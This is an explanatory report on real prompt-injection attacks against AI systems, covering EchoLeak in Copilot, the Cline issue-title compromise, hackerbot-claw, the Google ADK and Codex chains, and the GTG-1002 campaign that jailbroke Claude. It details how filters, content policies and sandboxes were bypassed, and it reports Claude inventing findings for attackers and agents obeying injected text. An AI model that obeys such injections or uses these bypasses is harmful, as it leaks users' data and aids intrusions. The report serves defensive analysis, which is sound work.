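When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history for related material and adds what it finds to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email the mailbox it searches. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim's researchers exploited this.

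The researchers first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. RAG systems commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An email about one subject will match few questions, so they wrote a long email with sections on several subjects that employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated their instructions in each section.

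Ravia doesn't give a retrieval rate, but a simple calculation shows why the number of subjects matters. If a share *q* of an employee's questions would retrieve the email, and the employee asks *k* unrelated questions, the probability that at least one of them retrieves it is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Over 20 questions, an email that matches 2% of questions has a 33% chance of being retrieved at least once, and one that matches 20% has a 99% chance. The attacker can also send the email to many employees and needs only one of them to ask about a subject the email matches.

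Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee does have to use Copilot, and SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack starts when they ask it about something the email covers. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead describes Copilot scanning emails in the background, which makes the attack sound more automatic than in Ravia's account.

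Once the email was in the prompt, its instructions directed the model to find the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. A server's owner can see every address that visitors request, so the attacker would receive the data as soon as a browser tried to load the address. Microsoft had several safeguards against this, but the researchers bypassed each one.

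| Safeguard | Purpose | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep injected instructions away from the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers | It missed a less common way of writing links and images |
| Content security policy | Stop the browser from loading images from unapproved websites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address on request |
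| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer used | The email included an instruction not to refer to it |

The email got past the classifier by ordinary evasion, as reworded spam gets past a spam filter. Ravia attributes the classifier's weakness partly to a shortage of good training examples of real injections. Office emails also often ask people to compile information, so a classifier that blocked every such request would block much legitimate mail.

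Because the link filter failed, the researchers had an attack that needed one click. They then replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images automatically. The content security policy blocked the image, so the researchers looked for an approved service that would pass the request on. A SharePoint service could do this, but only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service could do it without an invitation.

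The link filter and the content security policy were conventional software with conventional security flaws. If the filter had recognised the other notation, the model would still have followed the email's instructions, but the stolen data would have stayed in the employee's chat window. If the content security policy had worked but the filter had not, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link.

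EchoLeak gave an attacker access only to data that was in the model's prompt at the time, such as earlier chat messages and documents that Copilot had retrieved. The attacker couldn't browse the company's files. The attack installed nothing, ran no program on the employee's computer and gave the attacker no account to log in to. A password in a retrieved document could give the attacker initial access, but using it would be a separate step.

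### The severity rating and the fix

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was very long for such a problem, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. The company tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study of the attack (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that Microsoft then completed the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

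The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical, which is the score given in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both treat it as a flaw that discloses information and that an attacker can exploit without an account or any action by the user.

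Microsoft told Fortune that it had dealt with the problem before any customers were affected. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports the company's position that nobody had exploited it. Aim knew of no affected customers either. Microsoft was well placed to check, because Copilot and the Teams service both ran on its servers, but its statement to Fortune doesn't explain what it checked.

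Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production. They are referring to a demonstration by researchers, not a theft.

### Similar flaws before and after

EchoLeak was new mainly because it did not require the user to click anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim reported EchoLeak.

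Another attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address with the data written into it. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or in monitoring software on a company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the research was not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

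ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak, another prompt injection vulnerability in Copilot, which researchers disclosed in June 2026. The instructions were in a link to Copilot's search page, so the victim had to click it. Phishing filters might not have flagged the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft domain. SearchLeak could expose emails, files and one-time login codes. The codes matter most for an intrusion, because an attacker who already has a stolen password may need only the code to log in.

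The agent Manus went further than Copilot by running code that arrived in an email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs researchers tested Manus with a connected Gmail account in 2026. When they put plainly worded instructions in an email, Manus warned its owner. The researchers concluded from its response that it had started to follow the instructions and stopped only when a security mechanism detected the danger.

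They then disguised a small piece of JavaScript with an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code while trying to decode it, apparently to read the email. The owner got the warning only afterwards. The code, a harmless test, ran in the agent's environment on a server, not on the owner's computer. TechRadar doesn't report that the researchers got into the owner's accounts from there. Salt Labs says the flaw no longer works.

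Running code is still more serious than leaking text, because it can give an attacker a foothold on the agent's machine. If that machine also holds credentials for publishing software, the attacker may reach many other companies, as happened with the coding agent Cline. Many people give agents broad access. In a Menlo survey cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had connected an agent to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

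### Injected instructions on public web pages

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far in this section. To find out what other people do, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*). They then checked the matches to exclude pages that only discussed the subject, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

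Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by apparent aim, and some injections appeared to have more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
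| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine targeted the AI system's own instructions and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 injections, counted under disruption, contained commands to delete files or database tables, for example. In the web crawl, website operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Most of the injections therefore seem to come from website owners who want to keep out AI programs that collect their content, not from people breaking into companies.

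The search could easily have missed a more careful attacker. It relied on known phrases, so it could miss an injection written like EchoLeak's email, which never mentioned AI. An attacker could also show the injection only to particular agents and serve a harmless page to everyone else. The crawl covers only public pages, and an intruder who wants a particular company's data is more likely to send an email.

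To test whether the injections worked, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of trials. Plain text removes the formatting that shows when a passage was hidden from human readers.

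The rate across all models fell from 3.9% for plain text to 1.1% for the page's HTML and 0.2% for the server's raw response. Khodayari and colleagues warn that the lower rates may reflect errors rather than resistance, because long inputs often exceeded a model's capacity. Errors occurred in 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the raw ones. However, excluding those trials raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so errors explain little of the difference.

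These figures cover crude injections, most of them copied from a few templates, and models that were only writing summaries. They are weak evidence of what a carefully prepared email could do to an agent with access to a company's files. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, so a model's warning is not reliable evidence that it resisted the injection.

### Criminal attempts and confirmed successes

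Google searched successive versions of the same public web crawl and found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes malicious injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. One contained full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and others were meant to delete files or obtain a secret key. Neither article identifies a victim of these attempts. Google and Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected that the attackers shared tools.

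The security company Zscaler tested whether such an attempt could succeed. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website Zscaler found that offered programmers a fake software library. Hidden text on the page directed AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tried it with 26 language models in an isolated environment. The agent paid the fee in tests with four of the models.

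The attackers' real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. Zscaler's test shows that the page could have worked on some agents, but the wallet's payments don't show that it did. In the test, 15% of the models paid, a much higher rate than that of models obeying injections in the summarising trials. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but an agent with a payment tool and a reason to use it is a more realistic target than a model writing a summary.

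Reports from August 2026 describe a growing criminal market for AI tools, most of which have nothing to do with injection. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing injection tools to use against agents. The previous day, the security company Trellix had published a survey of tools already on sale. According to @IT's *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える*, these included a program that plans attacks, software that disguises malware, an unrestricted chatbot from $8 a month, and stolen access to commercial AI services, none of which injects instructions into a victim's agent.

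Criminals are also talking about agents more. The company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect models to tools) rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). The figure combines the three subjects, so it doesn't show how much of the increase concerned injection. Some people who post about agents may also be using them to attack others. One forum member described breaking into a company's Notion account with an agent that controls a browser.

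### Limiting what a misled assistant can do

If some injections will always get through, the safest defences are outside the model. David C recommends safeguards that restrict what the system can do and don't depend on a language model's judgement. He passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company has no right to read its internal files, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to read them either.

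This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also make Copilot less useful. For example, Copilot has to read a customer's email and the company's internal price list together to tell an employee whether the customer's request fits the list. Reddy and Gujral suggest a compromise in which the assistant uses only internal sources by default and includes outside ones when the user explicitly asks. That would protect employees who ask about leave or onboarding, but not the employee checking the price list, who would have to include the customer's email.

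In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the developer and writer Simon Willison calls EchoLeak another example of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. For Copilot, the way to send data out was the easiest to remove, because an office assistant can answer most questions without loading images from outside servers. It is harder to remove from an agent whose job is to send emails or browse the web.

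Reddy and Gujral likewise expect strict limits on outgoing requests to block the automatic leak, and expect labels around outside text to fail if used alone. They ran no experiments, so this is a judgement about the design. They also propose asking the user to approve risky actions, which works only if approval requests are rare enough for people to read them.

David C advises companies to log what their agents do, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and a series of failed actions may expose the attacker. This would help against someone who experiments on the victim's own system. But Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot, and an attacker could do the same on a separate subscription without leaving anything in the victim's logs.

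A more ambitious approach separates instructions from data in the software around the model. David C cites an early example, the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. The paper presents a system called CaMeL, which uses two language models and an ordinary program, the interpreter.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the delivery address in a supplier's latest email and enter it on an order form. The planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address, and fill in the form. The reading model extracts the address from the email but can't use any tools. The interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.

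The email may also contain an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, but the program has no step that does so, and the reading model can't add one. The email can still cause the reading model to return a false address, so the interpreter checks each action against security rules before carrying it out. For example, a rule might forbid using an address from an outside email to determine who receives an internal document.

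CaMeL resembles a parameterised query because it fixes the commands before it reads the untrusted text. David C is right that a language model can't enforce this separation internally, but a system built around the model can enforce part of it. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%.

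The loss could be larger for agents with less predictable work. A request such as "deal with whatever this customer is asking for" can't become a complete plan until some model has read the customer's email. The guarantees also don't cover whether an answer is true, so an injected email could still produce a misleading summary. Someone also has to write the rules, and to stop EchoLeak, those rules would have to treat loading an image as sending data. Microsoft restricted where images could come from, but its list of approved sites included a service that forwarded requests to anyone. An interpreter would have enforced a rule with the same gap.

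## The Cline compromise: from an issue title to a published package

Unlike EchoLeak, which was a researchers' demonstration, the Cline compromise affected real users. On 17 February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of the AI coding tool Cline that installed a second AI agent on users' computers. Several accounts trace this release to a prompt injection in the title of a bug report. If they are right, manipulating a deployed model was the first step in a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software before it reaches its users.

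### An agent that any stranger could write to

Cline's developers keep its source code on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request. People use Cline as an extension for code editors such as VS Code, or as a command-line program installed from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

On 21 December 2025, the developers added a workflow, a task that GitHub runs automatically. Whenever someone opened an issue, the workflow started Anthropic's model Claude to analyse it and reply. Adnan Khan reports in *Clinejection* that any GitHub user could trigger the workflow. Claude could run shell commands, edit files and search the web, which is much more access than sorting bug reports requires.

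A warning about this combination was already public when Cline added its workflow. Seventeen days earlier, on 4 December, *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported that the security company Aikido had found workflows inserting strangers' text into the prompts of agents with powerful tools. Aikido named the problem PromptPwnd.

### How a title could lead to a release

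The workflow copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt, where the model could mistake it for an instruction, as Copilot did with the EchoLeak email. Khan wrote a title claiming Claude had to install a helper package before continuing. An npm package can contain a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code would run without Claude reading it. Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried.

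An attacker who got this far could run code on a temporary machine with few privileges. The workflow could read Cline's code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. The only valuable secret the attacker could reach directly was the key for Cline's paid access to Claude. The remaining steps of the attack didn't involve a model.

GitHub workflows can save time by storing files, such as the outside libraries a program needs, in a cache. All workflows on a repository's main branch share one cache, including those that don't need it. Every night, another Cline workflow took libraries from this cache and published a test version of the product. It found the files by a label calculated from its list of required libraries. The label identified what the files were supposed to be, but not who had put them there.

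A workflow can't overwrite a file in the cache, but GitHub deletes the least recently used files when the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. Since November 2025 it has done this immediately instead of once a day. An attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk until the real libraries are deleted, then store altered ones under the same labels. Khan had already published a tool, Cacheract, that automates this. The next nightly workflow run would load the altered files and run the attacker's code, which could read the tokens (passwords for software) that Cline used for publishing.

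Those tokens also worked for ordinary releases. The two editor-extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than a single product, and Cline published its test and ordinary versions in the same npm package. Cline later told Khan that its production workflow required a maintainer's approval, but this gave little protection because someone with a stolen token can publish from any computer without using that workflow.

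| Step | Weakness | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's title changes what Claude does | The model follows instructions in text it was supposed to sort | Model |
| Claude runs the attacker's code | Anyone can start an agent that has a shell | Permissions around the model |
| Altered files reach the nightly workflow | Workflows with very different privileges share a cache | Build system |
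| The attacker's code reads the tokens | A workflow that holds publishing tokens trusts cached files | Build system |
| A token for test versions publishes an ordinary release | Both kinds of release use the same credentials | Build system |

Khan points out that attackers previously had to reach such build systems by contributing code, compromising a maintainer or exploiting a conventional flaw in a workflow. With Cline, an attacker only had to open an issue. A test of the model alone would miss most of this chain. *GitInject* (2026) presents a framework that creates temporary GitHub repositories and triggers real workflow runs, whereas earlier tests of agents simulated their tools.

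### From the first report to the release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw to Cline through GitHub's private reporting system and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injected instruction in its title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly workflow fails in unusual ways |
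| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the vulnerable workflows and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline tokens |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all previously issued tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes cline 2.3.0 with a stolen token |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and then marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

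### How the attacker got the token

Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title and the shared cache, then states that a third party used a token that was still active. It doesn't say outright how the attacker got the token. The Hacker News (2026) goes further, reporting that the attack followed the chain Khan had described. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* is closer to the evidence, noting that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen.

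*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of an attempted injection. Bargury used an AI investigation tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. The account that opened it had a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation. The issue's title was an instruction for Claude to install a package from the attacker's copy of Cline's repository. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

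The title copied one of Khan's tests. Khan had tried his attack on a public copy of Cline's repository, where anyone could read the test issues from 2 January. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. The attacker probably learned the method from those tests rather than from Khan's blog post, which appeared 12 days after the malicious issue. Cline's silence left the attacker time to use it.

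Khan found good evidence that someone had poisoned the cache. In several of the failed nightly runs, a routine clean-up step had stopped without producing any output, which can happen when Cacheract doesn't install properly. In one run, the cached files lacked the expected libraries but had still altered that step. Khan wrote that he couldn't tell whether whoever did it had got in through the issue-sorting workflow, although it was the most obvious route.

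None of these accounts includes a log showing whether Claude installed the package in response to the issue of 28 January. Prompt injection is still the most likely explanation, because the order of events closely fits the published chain and none of the accounts proposes another route.

The attacker's identity is less clear. Bargury believes a bug hunter was behind both the issue and the release. The account that opened the issue had just attacked a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and the release contained no malware. But the account's owner, the anonymous person who wrote to Khan and the person who published the release could be different people.

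### Why revoking the tokens failed

Cline closed the way in by removing the issue-sorting workflow, but a stolen token keeps working until its owner revokes it. On 9 February, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. According to Rizwan, staff checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens and saw no active ones. The page didn't list the exposed token.

Khan's account includes a warning that the post-mortem omits. On 10 February, he forwarded Cline the anonymous claim that its tokens for npm and OpenVSX, an extension marketplace, still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had completed a full rotation, which means replacing every publishing credential and revoking the old ones. After the unauthorised release, it told Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully. Cline therefore had a specific reason to test the old npm token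 six days before someone used it.

*Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) identifies another cause. Cline had already set up trusted publishing, which lets an approved GitHub workflow publish to npm with a short-lived credential. But npm's records suggest that Cline hadn't disabled publishing with older, long-lived tokens. If it had, deleting the wrong token would not have mattered.

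Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security company StepSecurity flagged version 2.3.0 after 14 minutes. The attacker's release was easy to spot because a user account had published it by hand and it lacked the signed record that links a package to its source code and build. But the version remained available for almost eight hours.

### What the figure of 4,000 counts

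Version 2.3.0 was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to Likhith. The number comes from StepSecurity, and the post-mortem contains no download count. Reports of the attack often give 4,000 as the number of victims, and later reports count computers instead of downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a headline from another blog, and The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* refers to roughly 4,000 developer systems.

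One computer can download a package several times. Automated build systems may fetch it again for every run, and security companies download new packages to scan them. The number of people affected could therefore be far below 4,000. Plate reports 418,545 downloads of Cline's package over the 30 days to 17 February. A day has three eight-hour periods, so the average for one such period is

418,545 / (30 × 3) ≈ 4,650

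The 4,000 downloads are thus about what the package would get in any eight hours. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads led to installations.

OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. The attacker left Cline's program unchanged and only added a script that installed OpenClaw alongside it. Likhith considers this dangerous because OpenClaw can run permanently in the background and some older versions had a critical security flaw. Plate considers the impact low because the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service. Plate's assessment fits the facts better, since the script requested the latest version, which should have included the fix for that flaw. Some malware directs AI tools on a victim's machine, but nobody is known to have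 given the agents installed here any instructions.

The attacker could have done much more with the same access. SafeDep points out that the added script could have installed a password stealer. The editor extensions would have been a larger target, with 5 million installs according to a Cline announcement that Khan cites, but Cline had successfully replaced their tokens on 9 February. Its audit found no other unauthorised release. In *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury questioned Cline's decision to rate the incident's severity as low. The rating reflects what the attacker chose to install more than the access they had.

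### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and promised that any future automation would be read-only and have no shell access. Workflows with publishing credentials no longer use the cache. All npm releases now go through trusted publishing, and staff must test that an old credential has stopped working rather than rely on a management page. Rizwan also announced a formal process for handling security reports and an outside audit of the build system.

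Each technical change breaks the chain at a different point. If Claude had no shell, an injected title might still produce a misleading reply, but Claude couldn't install a package. If the nightly workflow ignored the cache, code running in the issue-sorting workflow would have no obvious way to reach the tokens. Trusted publishing leaves no long-lived token to steal, but an attacker whose code runs inside the approved workflow could still alter the package before the workflow publishes it.

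Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate package name with separate credentials. An attacker who stole the nightly token could then reach only the people who test early versions. Rizwan doesn't list this among Cline's changes.

Likhith recommends that projects protect themselves by waiting before they accept a new version of a package. StepSecurity's own product waits two days by default, which would have been long enough to avoid version 2.3.0. Plate suggests refusing versions that lack a signed build record. He admits that checking this by hand is impractical for a project with hundreds of indirect dependencies, and wants npm and other package managers to support it.

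### A bot that Claude refused to obey

Ten days after the Cline release, an attacker tried prompt injection on a similar workflow at Datadog, which makes monitoring software. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes the attacker as an AI agent called hackerbot-claw. According to its GitHub page, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. It opened two issues in a repository where Datadog used Claude to assign issues to teams. In them, it instructed Claude to relabel every open issue and edit a file that controls who reviews code. Claude recognised both issues as attacks and continued sorting.

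The bot also attacked ambient-code, an open-source project that used Claude to review proposed changes. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the bot replaced the project instructions file that Claude read before each review. The first replacement asked for unauthorised changes and a false approval, and the second disguised similar requests as ordinary review guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both and warned the maintainers. The workflow also limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting, so it couldn't have changed the code even if it had obeyed.

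Hackerbot-claw had more success with conventional flaws, which it could exploit without a model making a mistake. In another Datadog repository, a workflow ran commands that the bot had hidden in a file name, but Datadog's other protections kept the bot from changing the main code. Trivy, a widely used security scanner, suffered much worse damage. The bot stole an access token by exploiting a workflow that ran outsiders' code with the repository's own privileges. The attacker then used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and upload a suspicious file to an extension marketplace.

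Claude's refusals are encouraging, but they cover only four injections. Both of the Datadog messages openly told it to ignore its instructions, while the title used against Cline looked like a routine set-up step. Hamsen and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimates of how often an attacker would succeed at least once: 21.7% in 100 attempts against Opus 4.6, 40.7% in 100 against Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% in only 10 against Haiku 4.5. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p*, the figure for Opus 4.6 means that

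1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> = 0.217

which gives a *p* of about 0.24%. An attacker who tried once on each of 1,000 equally exposed workflows could then expect two or three successes. Real attempts aren't independent, because a message that fools a model in one repository will often fool it in others. Hamsen and colleagues count more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's Claude Code action, the component Cline used, though many of them may give strangers no way to reach the model. An attacker who doesn't care which project to break into can therefore make use of a very low success rate.

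### The same weakness at Google and OpenAI

Researchers kept finding similar workflows after the Cline release. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security demonstrated attacks on workflows built around coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The vendors issued fixes, but Novee found similar settings in more than 100 public repositories. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 AI-assisted components for such workflows and describes two attack routes. An outsider's text can reach the agent's prompt directly, as it did at Cline, or it can influence agent output that a later script uses.

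An attack on Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents, combined the two routes. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) describes the demonstration by Pillar Security. One agent analysed new issues and posted its replies through a bot account. A second agent, which could change code, started when a trusted collaborator posted a certain command. The researchers opened an issue that made the first agent post the command. Because the bot was a collaborator, the second workflow accepted the command without checking who had prompted the bot to post it.

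Google had limited the second agent's shell to two programs, one of which was Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. But the agent could also write files, and Git can be configured to run other programs, so the researchers still ran their own code. They also extracted the bot's access token. Google deleted three workflows in June 2026. The Hacker News identified no criminal use of the flaw and no compromised release.

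The closest parallel to the Cline attack is an exploit chain that Worty and Madder, two researchers at the security company Depi, found at OpenAI. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026) describes how they targeted the workflow that labels issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They used an injected issue to run their code, then used cache poisoning to reach the process that publishes Codex on npm, where developers download it millions of times a month. Because OpenAI ran the agent in a sandbox, they also had to escape from it, which the Cline attack didn't require. They report gaining control over what OpenAI could publish as the official package, and they disclosed the chain in November 2026 with OpenAI's permission.

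## Models persuaded to carry out the intrusion themselves

Hackerbot-claw's operator was apparently using Claude to carry out intrusions. The target of such an attack may not use AI at all. Developers train commercial models to refuse this work, so an intruder usually has to jailbreak the model first.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, but some news coverage, including CyberScoop's *China’s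 ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, reported at least 30 breached organisations.

The operators wrote a program that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Claude could run ordinary security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. It mapped a target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them. Once a human approved, it used that code to get in, collected passwords, and searched databases for useful information.

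The operators deceived Claude into cooperating by presenting the work as defensive testing by a legitimate cybersecurity firm. Each task they gave it looked legitimate on its own, and they left out the context that would have revealed its purpose. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them, but by then the group had already broken into some of its targets.

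### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to exploit a vulnerability or which data to take. The company based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain the calculation. In one sequence it describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the working time was between about 1% and 14%.

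The estimate leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that humans did it. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, but said the campaign was "not fully automatic". It is therefore better evidence that AI lets a few skilled people attack many targets than that a model can run an espionage campaign alone.

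Claude's errors also kept humans involved. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic doesn't say how often these errors occurred.

### What outsiders could check

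Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which security companies usually include with a report like this. These are details, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other companies can look for in their own records. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could already detect the tools it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often humans had to intervene. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

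Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others it had agreements with. Those organisations could look for the same attackers, but the reply doesn't help anyone else check the attribution to China or the figure of 80 to 90%. It also doesn't answer Easterly's questions about the model's contribution.

Anthropic's public summary at first gave the attack speed as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic could see the group's requests, so its account is good evidence of how the group used Claude, but outsiders cannot verify the numbers.

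### The Nx malware and its victims' AI tools

Three weeks before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, another attacker used the victims' own AI tools. The attacker targeted Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. As in the later attack on Cline, the attacker exploited a vulnerable GitHub workflow, stole a token for publishing on npm, and released malicious versions of Nx. These versions appeared on 26 August 2025 and stayed online for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) of StepSecurity.

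According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the malware's ordinary code collected passwords and tokens from a developer's computer and posted them publicly through the victim's GitHub account. The malware also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with their permission checks switched off, and told them to list files that might contain secrets. The attacker already had access to the computer and was using the AI tools to find more to steal.

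Wiz and the security company GitGuardian both examined the leaked data. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counted the computers that produced the list the malware had requested, while Wiz looked at refusals and whether the theft succeeded.

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims with at least one AI tool installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Requests that Claude refused | Almost 25% | No figure |
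| Computers where an AI tool wrote the requested list | No figure | 95 of 366 (26%) |
| Cases in which the AI tools helped steal data | Under 25% | No figure |

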